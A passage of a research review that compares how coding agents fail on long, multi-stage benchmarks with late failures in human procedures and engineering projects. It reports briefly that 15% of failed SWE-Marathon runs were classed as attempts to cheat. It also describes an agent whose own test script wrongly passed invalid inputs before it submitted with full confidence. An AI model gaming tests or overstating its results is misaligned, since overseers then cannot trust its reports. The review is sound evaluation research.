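The strongest agents may also become more likely to fail as a task goes on. Their failures were spread fairly evenly, with 19.1% in the last fifth. But these agents fail most of the tasks, so far fewer runs reach the last fifth, and a similar number of failures there is a larger share of the remaining runs. If a third of their runs finish, for example, about 10% of all runs fail in the first fifth, and about 28% of the runs that reach the last fifth fail there. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can't produce this pattern, because it pushes the pooled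 hazard down. The later requests also don't seem much harder in themselves, since the single-round scores are steady.

This evidence would be more persuasive if the analysis counted each run once. The three strongest agents had 312 scheduled attempts between them, yet the analysis includes 993 failed runs. The benchmark's records count an interrupted run and its resumption as separate runs, and a run that resumes at round 8 can only fail late.

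### New features and old tests

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), first called EvoClaw, tests agents on larger pieces of work and lets them continue after a failure. It reconstructs the history of seven open-source projects in five programming languages as 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of development that changes an average of about 27 files. A milestone becomes available once the agent has submitted the ones it depends on. In the isolated version of the test, the agent starts each milestone from the project's correct code.

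Agents scored over 80% on isolated milestones, but the best score in continuous work was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenHands harness. The drop was steepest on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

These scores aren't success rates. For each milestone, *recall* is the share of the tests for new behavior that the agent makes pass. *Precision* compares the new tests it fixes with the old tests it breaks:

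precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either one is low. A typical milestone has about 17 tests for new behavior and 6,218 for old behavior, so an agent can complete the feature and still score low by breaking a small share of the old tests. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 170 old ones, under 3% of the total, has a precision of about 10% and a score of about 17%.

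The high isolated scores also result partly from how the researchers built the benchmark. They had a strong agent attempt each milestone in isolation, studied the tests it failed and added missing details to the instructions. After several rounds, leading models typically scored 80% to 90%. This is a sensible way to make sure the milestones are solvable, but the 80% is therefore not an independent finding about how well agents handle such work.

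Deng and colleagues added up recall and precision over each project. Total recall grew almost in a straight line, particularly for the best models, so agents kept delivering new features at a fairly steady rate. Total precision leveled off for every model. They conclude that agents keep their ability to write new code but can't prevent regressions from accumulating.

The flattening can happen even if agents make mistakes at a constant rate. The old tests for a milestone are those that pass in the correct version of the project, so a feature that the agent broke or never finished can apparently count against it at every later milestone. Suppose that at each milestone an agent passes all 17 new tests but makes one lasting mistake that breaks a different 20 old tests. Its precision is 47% at the first milestone, 15% at the fifth and 8% at the tenth. The codebase is still getting worse, because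 the mistakes accumulate.

Deng and colleagues studied where failures began in runs by Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. They followed each test that went from passing to failing through the later milestones. As projects went on, a growing share of the problems were failures inherited from earlier milestones or tests that could no longer run. A language model assigned the causes, attributing about 57% of all recorded events to faulty logic in code that had the right aim and the rest to missing components or unnecessary changes. These figures count events, so an early mistake that lasts through ten milestones weighs more than one that the agent soon repairs.

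In the middle of a project, the agents needed fewer turns per milestone than in isolation, typically about 83% as many at the lowest point, because they already knew the code. Late in the project they needed more, because the extra work of getting around old errors outweighed this advantage. Near the end, some agents edited frantically and others gave up early.

Agents also ran more and more tests until about 70% or 80% of the way through a project, then ran fewer. Agents that kept editing the same files without running tests scored worst. More testing didn't always go with higher scores, since Gemini 3.1 Pro tested heavily and scored only 23%. Within each harness, models that spent more effort reading and searching the code tended to score higher. Deng and colleagues didn't vary these habits experimentally, so better models may simply have better habits.

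Agents rarely completed a milestone in full. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest completion rate, at 13.37%, and most of the milestones that agents completed came early or depended on little earlier work. This rate is the benchmark's closest measure of whole-task success, but there is no matching rate for isolated milestones. Calculating a horizon residual would require that rate for each milestone, to multiply into a prediction, and the share of continuous runs that complete every milestone on a chain of dependencies. With completion rates this low, measuring that share might take hundreds of runs even for a short chain, and Deng and colleagues put the cost of one full evaluation at about $500.

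## What decays in a growing codebase and where failed runs go wrong

In ChainSWE and EvoCode-Bench, agents usually scored lower when they continued from their own code than when they started from correct code. Those scores don't show what was wrong with the agents' code or when it went wrong. To find out, researchers have measured the program after each stage, even when it passed its tests, and read the records of failed runs to locate the first mistake.

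### Complexity that collects in a few functions

Orlanski and colleagues measured the programs that agents wrote for SlopCodeBench, a benchmark of 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. The agent never sees the tests, and the specification describes only what a user of the program would see, so the agent has to choose the internal design itself.

The main measure of decay is *structural erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that lies in its most complicated functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of branches in a function plus one, and gives each function a mass:

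mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = (mass of functions with complexity above 10) / (mass of all functions)

Suppose a program has six functions with a complexity of 5 and 25 lines each, and one function with a complexity of 15 and 100 lines. The six small functions together have a mass of 150, the same as the large one, so erosion is 50%. If the agent adds a feature by putting ten more branches and 44 more lines into the large function, erosion rises to 67%. If it writes two more small functions instead, erosion falls to 43%.

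Claude Opus 4.7 did the first of these repeatedly on a problem called forge. At the first checkpoint, its `main()` function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and it read command-line options with a standard Python library. By the eighth, the agent had replaced the library call with its own loop. Each of seven options had two nearly identical branches, such as one for `--role x` and one for `--role=x`, and the agent never moved the repeated code into a shared function. `main()` now had 240 lines and a complexity of 92, so its mass had risen from about 80 to about 1,425. In the code-search problem, one solution likewise ended with a 117-line function that had a separate branch for each kind of search.

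Across all runs, the average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Some of that increase is expected because bigger programs have more functions. But erosion, which is a share rather than a count, also rose in 77% of runs. Verbosity, the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, rose in 75.5% of runs. Duplication nearly doubled while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed, so the increase in verbosity came mainly from duplication.

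### Scores that fall for several possible reasons

No agent passed every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5 had the highest strict score, passing all tests, including those from earlier checkpoints, at 29 of 196 checkpoints (14.8%). Counting only the new tests at each checkpoint, it passed 55 (28.1%). So at nearly half the checkpoints where the agent got all the new work right, it failed at least one earlier test.

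The risk of failure compounds across checkpoints, and that alone is enough to explain why GPT-5.5 finished no problems. If it had a steady 28.1% chance of passing each checkpoint, and one failure ruined the problem, it would finish about one problem in every eight runs of the entire benchmark.

The decline from one checkpoint to the next is harder to explain. Orlanski and colleagues also report a core score, which counts only tests of behavior that the specification states or shows. The average core score fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. Every checkpoint began with a new conversation, so a long conversation can't be the cause. The remaining possible causes are that the requests got harder, the program got larger, and the program got worse.

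Orlanski and colleagues deliberately did not start any runs from correct reference code, because replacing the agent's code would remove the effects of its early decisions. That is a good reason to keep correct code out of the main test, but a second set of runs from that code would have shown how hard the late checkpoints are on their own, which would help separate that difficulty from the effects of early decisions.

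Pass rates also fell by different amounts for different kinds of tests. The rate on more thorough hidden tests of the program's functions fell only from 62.7% to 57.7%. If messy code were the main problem, it would be strange for the behavior described in the specification to suffer so much more than the rest. Later specifications may state more behavior, in which case more has to work for a checkpoint to pass its core tests.

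Erosion barely predicted failure. The correlation between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next checkpoint was −0.018. The number of lines of code was a better predictor, at −0.212. That is consistent with the pairwise-conflict model, in which a program with more requirements has more ways to break, but also with a simpler explanation, that programs are longest when the requests are hardest. Both measures were better at predicting the cost of the next checkpoint, with correlations of 0.167 for erosion and 0.502 for lines of code. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled over the course of a problem. Decaying code may therefore increase the effort agents need before it makes them fail more often.

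### Human repositories

To see whether this decay is normal, Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 Python projects on GitHub, using up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each. Average erosion was 0.34 in the latest versions of these projects, compared with 0.68 in the agents' programs. Erosion varied little with popularity, averaging 0.33 in hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars and 0.37 in projects with over 10,000.

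Erosion rose over time in 53% of human projects and 77% of agent runs. The human figure comes from 196 of the 473 projects and is close to what we would expect if erosion were as likely to fall as to rise. The difference is much smaller for verbosity, which rose in 68% of human projects and 75.5% of agent runs.

Most of the gap in erosion between agents and people seems to exist before the agents extend any code. The agents' erosion rose by an average of 0.026 per checkpoint, which adds up to a little over 0.1 across a typical problem of five or six checkpoints. They therefore probably started at around 0.6, already far above the human average, because the first functions they wrote were already complicated.

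The human projects are not a matched control either. They are projects that people chose to keep maintaining, and many were already mature at the first sampled commit. Agents' erosion grew five times as fast per step, but the steps are very different, since a commit might fix one typo while a checkpoint adds a major feature. A fair comparison would give human programmers the same 36 problems, one checkpoint at a time, without telling them what comes next.

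### Cleaner code, but not better results

If messy code causes late failures, cleaner code should reduce them. Orlanski and colleagues tried a prompt that told agents to avoid huge functions, heavy nesting, needless checks and similar faults. It worked on the code but not on the scores:

| Model | Erosion, plain prompt | Erosion, quality prompt | Strict score, plain prompt | Strict score, quality prompt |
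|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

With the quality prompt, GPT-5.5's programs had less erosion than the average human project, yet they passed 18 checkpoints instead of 29. This is some evidence that erosion isn't an important cause of failure, but it isn't conclusive because the prompt changed other things too. For instance, it discouraged abnormal defensive checks, and some of the hidden tests cover error handling. A second prompt, which asked for a plan before any code, also reduced erosion and lowered the strict score for all three models.

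Neither prompt generally slowed the decay. Programs started out cleaner and then got worse at about the same rate as before, although GPT-5.4's code improved from start to finish under the quality prompt. The agents also had no reason to prepare for later requests. The plain prompt told them they only needed to implement the specification, so a programmer who took it literally wouldn't have spent time on a flexible design.

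### Corrections that don't restore the whole program

In SlopCodeBench, the agent is never told that it has failed. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when it is. The paper's benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks in existing software projects, each with two to eight stages, and tests 12 models, including more recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra. The agent keeps its code and conversation throughout.

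Each model did every task in three ways. On average, the models completed 40.3% of tasks when they received all the requirements at once, 51.6% when the requirements came one stage at a time, and 64.1% when a simulated user also reported failures and allowed up to two corrections per stage. GPT-6 Astra did best in all three, with 59.0%, 68.9% and 72.1%.

Agents did better in FeatureLoop when requirements arrived gradually, whereas Laban and colleagues found that models get lost when a request arrives in pieces. Their pieces were fragments of a single request, and a model could guess wrongly before it had seen them all. In FeatureLoop, each stage is a usable request, and the agent gets a separate working session for it. The evaluator also checks what already works and asks only for what is missing, which gives the agent useful information. A longer sequence of requests therefore doesn't have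 to hurt performance, at least when each one comes with more time to work.

Corrections helped less than the final scores suggest. When a stage failed and the agent received a failure report, it got everything working within two corrections only 15.4% of the time, or about 8% per correction. By contrast, when a request for new behavior contained information the agents couldn't have known earlier, they got that behavior right on the first response 77.3% of the time.

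These are different standards, since a stage passes only if every requirement so far works, but the gap is too large for that to be the only cause. The failed stages are likely to be the hard ones, as with the failed SWE-agent edits mentioned earlier. The 15.4% may also count some mistakes several times. Suppose an agent makes two mistakes on different tasks. The first makes one stage fail before the agent repairs it, but it never repairs the second, which makes four stages in a row fail. The agent has repaired half its mistakes but only one of the five failed stages.

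After 20.9% of successful repairs, another stated requirement was still unmet. Agents also broke 11.4% of the requirements that had passed at an earlier stage. A task ends with about four groups of requirements. If each of the first three independently has an 11.4% chance of breaking, at least one will break in about 30% of tasks.

An agent that is good at repairing a program isn't always good at avoiding breaking it. DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash both completed 70.5% of tasks with corrections. V4 repaired about twice as large a share of its failed stages as V4.1 did, but V4.1 kept more of its working features intact. Grok 4.6 had the highest repair rate of all the models and the lowest rate of keeping features working. In the model of clean, contaminated and failed runs, these agents reach similar results with different contamination and recovery rates.

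Feng and colleagues also inspected the failed runs. In 75.3% of them, the agent had not checked the feature as a user would encounter it, or had tested a stand-in instead. For example, an agent might test a new merging function and find that it works, even though the live program still calls the old one. On tasks that no model completed, 32.4% of failures came mainly from parts of the program handling the same data inconsistently, compared with 2.6% on tasks that some models completed. Repairing one function doesn't fix an inconsistency between several, which may be why so many corrections failed.

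### Runs that last for hours

Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the longest runs here in *SWE-Marathon*. Their 20 tasks include writing a C compiler, rewriting Kubernetes (a large system for managing servers) in another programming language, and building a working copy of Slack. They estimate that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each task, while the agents got 2 to 10 hours. No combination of model and harness succeeded in more than 30% of its runs, and success usually requires passing every test.

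Compaction looks very harmful in runs with Terminus 2, an open-source harness. None of the 71 runs whose history the harness summarized succeeded, compared with 8.9% of those without a summary. If both groups had the same 8.9% chance of success, the probability of no successes in 71 runs would be about 1 in 750, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference.

But a run is compacted only if it lasts long enough to fill the model's context window, and it may last that long because the agent is stuck. Three of the seven models in Terminus 2 also had smaller windows, of about 200,000 to 260,000 tokens, while the other four had windows of a million. Those three, or the same models in other harnesses, also had lower core scores on SlopCodeBench than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Compaction may therefore be a sign of a weaker model on a harder task. To measure its effect, researchers would have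 to take runs that had reached the same point and summarize the history in a random half of them.

Using more tokens was only a weak sign of failure. When Desai and colleagues ranked the runs of each task by tokens used, the lowest fifth succeeded 11.3% of the time and the highest fifth 8.3%. The relation also varied by task. In one task, converting a robotics model to a different software library, successful runs used about a quarter as many tokens as failed ones. In another, matching up two biological networks, successful and failed runs used nearly the same number.

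Repeated actions were a much stronger sign. Some agents issued the same command many times in a row, in one case 877 times. Claude Code succeeded in 41.9% of runs with the shortest streaks and 3.2% of those with the longest. Desai and colleagues take this as evidence that agents' behavior degrades in a long context. They may be right, but a longer run has more chances to contain a long streak, and an agent that doesn't know how to proceed may repeat itself at any point.

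Nearly a third of the classified failures were timeouts, and the agents could not see how much time they had left. A person who knows the deadline is in twenty minutes will stop adding features and make sure the program runs, but an agent without that information may be in the middle of a large change when the harness stops it. Showing agents the time remaining might prevent some of these late failures.

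### A run that passed 34,212 tests

One run in SWE-Marathon shows how an early mistake can go unnoticed until the end. The agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, had to finish a partly written interpreter for WebAssembly, a compact format for programs that run in web browsers. The interpreter had two bugs planted in it. The agent had to add a large set of new instructions and then pass all 31,767 official test cases, some of which require the interpreter to reject an invalid program.

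The agent wrote its own test script, which silently passed some of the cases where the interpreter was supposed to reject the input. The agent therefore could not learn from its tests that the interpreter was too permissive. The script reported 34,212 passes and no failures, and the agent submitted its work with full confidence. The official tests included the cases that the script had let through, and the run failed.

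The run failed at the last step, but the decisive mistake came earlier, when the agent trusted a test script it had never checked against an invalid program. The interpreter's faults may have existed before the script did, in which case a better script would have exposed them while there was still time to fix them. Delayed exposure and a strict final check are enough to explain the late failure, even if the agent did not get worse during the run.

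Another run by the same model and harness failed differently near the end. With little time left, the agent submitted a C compiler that passed 778 of 780 visible tests, calling it the final version. The scoring gave no partial credit, so the run counted the same as one that had produced nothing. It also counted as premature termination, since the agent could have kept working on the last two tests.

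### What to call a failure

Reading individual runs takes a lot of time, so researchers use language models to sort large numbers of them into categories. Wang and colleagues, in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, did this for web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They collected more than 3,100 runs, mainly with GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. (They give the same figure for all their runs and for the failed ones, so the exact number of failures is unclear.)

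The researchers lengthened tasks either by inserting steps that the agent couldn't skip, such as a check of file permissions, or by combining several separate tasks into one. In all four areas, success held up or declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few additions for web tasks and much later for database tasks. For combined tasks, such a drop indicates more than the accumulated chance of failing each task only if the success rate falls below the product of the rates for the separate tasks.

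Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven categories. Disturbances in the environment, misread instructions, bad plans and errors that build on earlier errors made up 72.5% of the total. The other three categories were false assumptions, memory limits and "catastrophic forgetting", in which the agent ignores an instruction that is still in its context. In one example, an agent shopping for new goods filters for them but, after a long series of pages, puts a refurbished item in the cart.

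They conclude that planning and memory failures dominate as tasks get longer. This is plausible, but some of it follows from the definitions. An agent can't build on an earlier error in its first step or run out of memory in a three-step task, so these failures would become more common in longer tasks even if the agent stayed the same.

The labels are also uncertain. Two experts labeled the same 40 failed runs, and their agreement was 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. With so few runs, their true agreement could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. The language model's agreement with one human was 0.84, also on 40 runs. This is higher than the agreement between the experts, possibly because the model learned that person's way of choosing between labels.

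How researchers count causes makes an even bigger difference. Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read 526 failed runs from half their tasks and assign each run one main cause. About 42% were faulty implementations, 31% were timeouts, 15% were attempts to cheat and 8% were agents stopping too soon. Inadequate checking by the agent was the main cause in only 4%, but the same model marked some weakness in checking in 524 of the 526 runs. Inadequate checking therefore explains almost none of the failures if researchers count only main causes, but almost all of them if they count any contributing cause. The higher figure is not very informative, because an agent that submits faulty work has by definition not caught the fault. No second model or person labeled these runs, so nobody knows how consistent the labels are.

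### How far back the first mistake lies

Finding out when a run goes wrong requires labelling its individual steps. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides human labels for 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs by five models. The tasks involve answering questions, researching topics on the web, calling software functions and serving customers under a company's rules. Two annotators independently labelled each step as useful, neutral or wrong, and they agreed on 89.1% of steps (kappa = 0.77).

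The timing of the first mistake depended on the kind of task. In the question-answering and web-research tasks, many first mistakes came at the first step, often because the agent called a tool incorrectly or had no workable plan. In customer service, they tended to come later. An agent would handle the opening requests correctly and then break a company rule or misunderstand a new request. This is one of the few direct observations of first errors coming late, but it could easily be because the task gets harder toward the end, since the customer keeps adding demands.

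Fan and colleagues don't report the distance from the first mistake to the end of a run, but their figures give a lower limit, because every wrong step comes at or after the first mistake. In failed customer-service runs, which averaged 15.8 steps, 48.0% of steps were wrong. On average, then, the first mistake came no later than about halfway through, at least seven or eight steps from the end. In failed question-answering runs, 64.6% of steps were wrong, so the first mistake came on average within roughly the first third.

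This fits the pattern in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, where failures that seemed late had often begun early. But the first mistake may not be the one that causes the failure. Even in successful customer-service runs, 8.0% of steps were wrong, so some mistakes were harmless or the agent recovered from them.

After a mistake, the annotators marked every step that depended on it as wrong until the agent corrected it or moved on to something unrelated. This made the labels more consistent, but it means that a single mistake can produce a long string of wrong steps. Anyone who uses these data to study how errors spread could misread such a string as evidence of self-conditioning, in which an agent's earlier mistakes make it more likely to make new ones.

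How long a run lasts also affects the counts of correct and wrong steps. The smallest of the five models, Qwen3-4B, succeeded least often but had a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before it could make many more mistakes. A stronger model that kept trying would have had more wrong steps.

Language models are much less reliable than people at this kind of labeling. Fan and colleagues tested 20 of them, and the best, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, labeled 81.6% of steps correctly. It correctly identified the first mistake in 65.8% of runs, a figure that includes runs with no mistakes, where it only had to report that there were none. Most models too often labeled wrong steps as useful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also relies on a language model's annotations for its finding that faults occur early, so that finding deserves similar caution.

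All of these runs are short compared with those in SWE-Marathon, where the typical run has 2,347 steps, about 150 times as many as a failed customer-service run. An analyst looking for the decisive mistake in a run that long has far more chances to pick the wrong step. The analyst can check the choice by restarting the agent just before and just after that step, as in the test for dead ends. This costs little for a 15-step conversation, but a single long run in SWE-Marathon can cost hundreds of dollars, and the test needs many restarts to measure a success rate below 30%.

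## Why people fail late in procedures and projects

Researchers can restart an agent just before a suspected mistake, but a person who starts again will remember the first attempt, so studies of people use other methods. Psychologists have volunteers repeat short procedures until they have made enough mistakes to count, and management researchers compare the plans of real projects with what happened. If people fail late for the same reasons as agents, the cause is probably something about long tasks in general; otherwise, agents' late failures may be due to how language models work.

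### Forgetting the last step

People sometimes forget steps in a procedure that come after they already have what they wanted. They take their money from a cash machine but not their card, leave the original in the photocopier, or drive away from the gas station without replacing the gas cap. Psychologists call this a *postcompletion error*.

Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, attribute errors such as leaving a bank card in a cash machine to the load on working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. While the customer still wants the cash, that goal helps them remember the remaining steps. Once they have the cash, the goal no longer helps, and they may forget the card if they are thinking about other things. This would explain why people who know a procedure well still sometimes forget its last step.

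The effect of load depends on the person's memory capacity. *Human Error as an Emergent Property of Action Selection and Task Place-Holding* presents a later computer model of such errors. The model's figure for this interaction is 45% in Byrne and Bovair's laboratory task, and its figure for the effect of interruptions on postcompletion errors is 30% in another task, Stock Trader.

These failures come at the end of a procedure, but its length has little to do with them, since a three-step procedure can have the same flaw. The remedy is to change the procedure. For example, many cash machines now have customers swipe the card and keep hold of it, so they can't leave it in the machine.

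### Losing one's place

People rarely make mistakes in routine procedures, so their mistakes are hard to study. One earlier experiment had each volunteer make 50 cups of coffee to produce enough errors. For *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014), Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick designed a harder procedure with seven steps, one for each letter of the word UNRAVEL. Each screen showed a letter and a digit, and the participant had to answer one question about them. At step U, the participant had to say whether a character was underlined or in italics. Step N asked whether the letter was near the start of the alphabet or far from it, and step R asked whether a character was red or yellow. After L, the participant went back to U.

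The screen didn't show which step came next, so participants had to remember their place. Because each step had its own pair of answer keys, every answer showed which step the participant thought they were on.

After about every six steps, a box appeared and participants had to type a few characters before continuing. This took 200 students an average of 4.4 seconds. Immediately after an interruption, they chose the wrong step 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% on the steps that followed. For another 100 students, the interruptions lasted only 2.8 seconds, about as long as one step of the main task, and the error rates were 4.3% and 2.0%. The interruptions didn't make students any worse at answering the question once they had picked the right step, so they had lost their place but not their general concentration.

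The extra risk of error after an interruption lasted for one step, and the error rate didn't change significantly between the second and fifth steps. In the terms used for agents, the hazard rate was roughly level, with a spike after each interruption.

The students worked in blocks of about 66 steps with ten interruptions. If errors are independent and all students are alike, a student with the longer interruptions would have about a 20% chance of getting through a block without losing their place, compared with about 30% without any interruptions. In this estimate, most failures come from the number of steps, and the interruptions add to them.

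The error rates depend partly on the experimental design. Altmann and colleagues told anyone who scored above 90% in a block to go faster, which probably produced more mistakes. They also judged each step by the one before it, as Sinha and colleagues did with the running sum, so a student who skipped N but then did R and A in order was counted as making one mistake, not two. In a procedure where a skipped step ruins the result, such as a surgical checklist, the same slips would do far more damage.

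Students lost their place more often in the middle of the word UNRAVEL than at its ends, perhaps because they treated each pass through the word as a unit. After an interruption, they tended to repeat the step they had just done, while without interruptions they tended to skip a step.

### Early success and later collapse

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner noticed that many people write to newspapers to say they could solve complicated political problems if someone let them try. He had volunteers run a simulated developing country, a small town called Lohhausen and various industrial firms. The Lohhausen model, in which a volunteer acted as mayor, had more than 2,000 variables.

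In a simulated region called Tanaland, volunteers held six planning sessions over ten simulated years. They could introduce as many measures as they liked, and at each session they could see how earlier measures had worked and cancel or change them. One volunteer improved medical care and the food supply, and the birth rate and life expectancy rose at first. But the food supply grew by a steady amount each year while the population grew by a steady percentage, so the population eventually outgrew the food supply and there was a famine.

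Some invented numbers show why this looks like success for so long. Suppose a region has 1,000 people and can feed 1,200. New wells and fertilizer let it feed another 120 people each year, and the population grows by 10% a year. The region starts with spare food for 200 people, which rises to 230 after two years and is still 189 after five. After eight years there is spare food for only 16 people, and a year later the region is short of food for 78. The shortage arises without a change in either growth rate.

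The volunteer is better off than the chess player who puts the first queen in a corner, because the volunteer could change course at any planning session. But they would have to look at the trend, since the current food supply looks adequate until it is nearly too late. Dörner (1990) therefore lists predicting how the system will develop among the demands of such tasks, along with clarifying one's goals and forming hypotheses about how the system works.

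These simulations are more useful as demonstrations than as measurements. Volunteers make different decisions from the first session, so they soon face different problems. With so many variables, it is also hard to say which decision caused a collapse. In Lohhausen, scores on intelligence tests correlated only weakly with success.

Later studies used other simulations. Dörner and Güss classified errors by watching people run a chocolate company, a tribe of semi-nomads in the Sahel and a firefighting operation. Hermida and Güss, in *Some Evidence for the Effectiveness of a Brief Error Management Training*, had 76 people run the chocolate company and 99 fight the fires, and gave half of them brief training on 16 common errors. They found some evidence that the training helped. If that holds up, some of these failures come from habits that people can change quickly rather than from limits on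 working memory, which brief training would do little to expand.

### Projects that stay nearly finished

Managers have long complained of projects that stay almost done for months. *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) describes projects that reach about 90% completion on schedule, then stall and finish in about twice the planned time. A senior manager told Ford and Sterman that the company's products took 225% of the projected time on average. The company could forecast these times only to within "plus or minus a project" because they varied so much, with a standard deviation of 85%.

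They give two examples from a leading semiconductor company, under invented names. Python, a medium-sized chip, had a 39-week schedule. It was 73% complete at the deadline and finished in week 69. Rattlesnake had a 34-week schedule and was apparently 79% complete at the deadline. Tests of the first prototype then revealed major problems, and tests of the second revealed more. The team had not planned for any second attempts, and it finished in week 81.

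Part of each delay came from an unrealistic plan. If Python had kept up its average pre-deadline pace, it would have finished in about week 53. So roughly half of its 30-week delay came from work that was slower than planned from the beginning, and the other half from a slowdown after the deadline. By the same calculation, Rattlesnake would have finished in about week 43, so the late slowdown accounts for 38 of its 47 weeks of delay.

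Abdel-Hamid (1988), in *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, reached a similar explanation by simulating a NASA software project. In his account, the syndrome arises when managers underestimate a project and also can't measure its progress well. If they could see how much work was complete, slow progress would reveal the underestimate early. When they can't, reported progress can follow the plan until little work is left on the list.

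The slowdown in such projects may therefore be partly an illusion. The early figures for Rattlesnake counted a design as finished while it still contained faults that prototype testing later exposed.

### The rework cycle

In Ford and Sterman's model, each completed task waits for a check. If the check finds no problem, the team approves the task and releases it to the people who need it. If the check finds an error, the people concerned agree on what to change, someone redoes the task, and it goes back for another check. Some faulty tasks pass the check and count as finished. People working on a later phase of the project may discover these tasks and send them back, but otherwise the customer will find the errors.

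In a hypothetical software project with 100 equal tasks, the team finishes ten a week. One in five contains an error that shows up only in a test of the whole program, which takes two weeks. Redoing a task takes as long as doing it the first time and carries the same risk of error. The plan allows ten weeks for the work and two for a single test.

| End of week | What has happened | Tasks reported finished | Tasks actually correct |
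|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The team has done every task once | 100 | 80 |
| 12 | The first full test exposes 20 errors | 80 | 80 |
| 14 | The team has redone 20 tasks | 100 | 96 |
| 16 | The second test exposes 4 errors | 96 | 96 |
| 17 | The team has redone 4 tasks | 100 | about 99 |
| 19 | The third test exposes about one error, or none | 99 or 100 | 99 or 100 |

The last four corrections have a 41% chance of all being right. If they are, the project finishes in week 19. If not, it needs about three more weeks. Reported progress reaches 80% in week 8 and never drops below that afterward, so the project looks nearly finished for more than half its duration.

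The team's error rate stays at 20% throughout. Suppose a quick test could expose each error as soon as the task is done. The team would still do about 125 tasks' worth of work, counting corrections, but it would correctly report 80% at week 10 and finish the work in week 12 or 13. One full test at the end would bring the total to about 15 weeks. The early tests would remove the stall even though the team is no more careful.

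The example leaves out tasks that depend on each other. If the team must also redo one sound task built on each faulty one, the total work rises from 125 tasks to 167.

Ford and Sterman found a similar amount of rework in their simulation of Python, where the work done came to 1.55 times the size of the project. Increasing the overlap between phases by half, so that people started work with less complete information, shortened the project by 22%. But the share of the work that reached the customer with errors rose from 5% to 6.7%, so some of the apparent gain came from sending the customer mistakes that the team would otherwise have corrected.

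### Keeping quiet about problems

The rework cycle does not require dishonesty, but people on real projects also hide errors they know about. A companion paper, *The Liar's Club* (Ford and Sterman, 2003), describes design engineers who put off reporting problems to avoid the paperwork that came with a change. At a defense contractor, people called the weekly meeting of team leaders "the liars' club" because everyone there hid that their part was behind schedule. Each leader hoped someone else would admit to a delay first, so that the deadline would move and the others could catch up without taking any blame.

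The paper compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people do better together if they cooperate but each is tempted to betray the other. Cooperation is desirable in most applications of the game, but here the engineers cooperate by keeping each other's secrets, which harms the project. They also expect to work together again, which makes their cooperation more stable.

Ford and Sterman simulated the Python project with all known errors concealed in the early phases. The project appeared to move faster for most of its original schedule but finished 38 weeks late, compared with 23 weeks late without concealment. Concealment raised total work from 134% to 200% of the project's size, because people had built more on each error by the time it was revealed.

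So concealment made the delay much worse, but most of the delay remained without it. Undiscovered errors and an optimistic plan were enough to make the project very late. Agents have no career to protect by concealing problems, but their work may still contain undiscovered errors.

The simulation is weaker evidence than the project records. Ford and Sterman fitted their model to Python by assuming that people concealed half the problems they found. They based this assumption on fieldwork at various companies, and nobody counted the real number. A model with so many adjustable parts can match one project's progress for the wrong reasons. The first paper also claims that technical dependencies alone can produce the syndrome. The simulation without concealment supports this claim better than the close match with Python does, because that match relies on assumed concealment.

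### Whether late corrections cost more

In the worked example, a task takes as long to redo in week 17 as it took to do in week 3. Many engineers would call that a large underestimate. They believe that an error takes much more work to fix the longer it stays in a project, because changing one sentence in the requirements can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and the manual.

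The best-known evidence is a chart in Barry Boehm's 1981 book, *Software Engineering Economics*, based on large projects at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. In the larger projects, the cost of a correction rises about a hundredfold before delivery. At later workshops, participants from Toshiba and IBM said that fixing a defect after delivery on large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much, respectively, as fixing it early.

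*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) reviewed this evidence and found that much of it was old and impossible to check. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine sources for the effect, but only Boehm's book contained data from real projects, and four of the others were fictitious examples. Some of the older evidence also showed a smaller effect. Boehm found a smaller increase for small projects, and NASA's space center in Houston reported that certain minor defects took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

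Menzies and colleagues then examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their working time to the minute and recorded the phases in which each defect entered and was removed. The table gives the median time to find, fix and check a defect.

| Where the defect entered | First review of that phase | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 33 minutes | 24 minutes |
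| Design | 11 minutes | 17 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Code | 10 minutes | 14 minutes | 13 minutes |

None of these increases passed the paper's statistical tests. The only increase that passed was for defects from the planning phase, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in tests of individual units of code. Menzies and colleagues conclude that the effect may occur in some projects but is not a general law.

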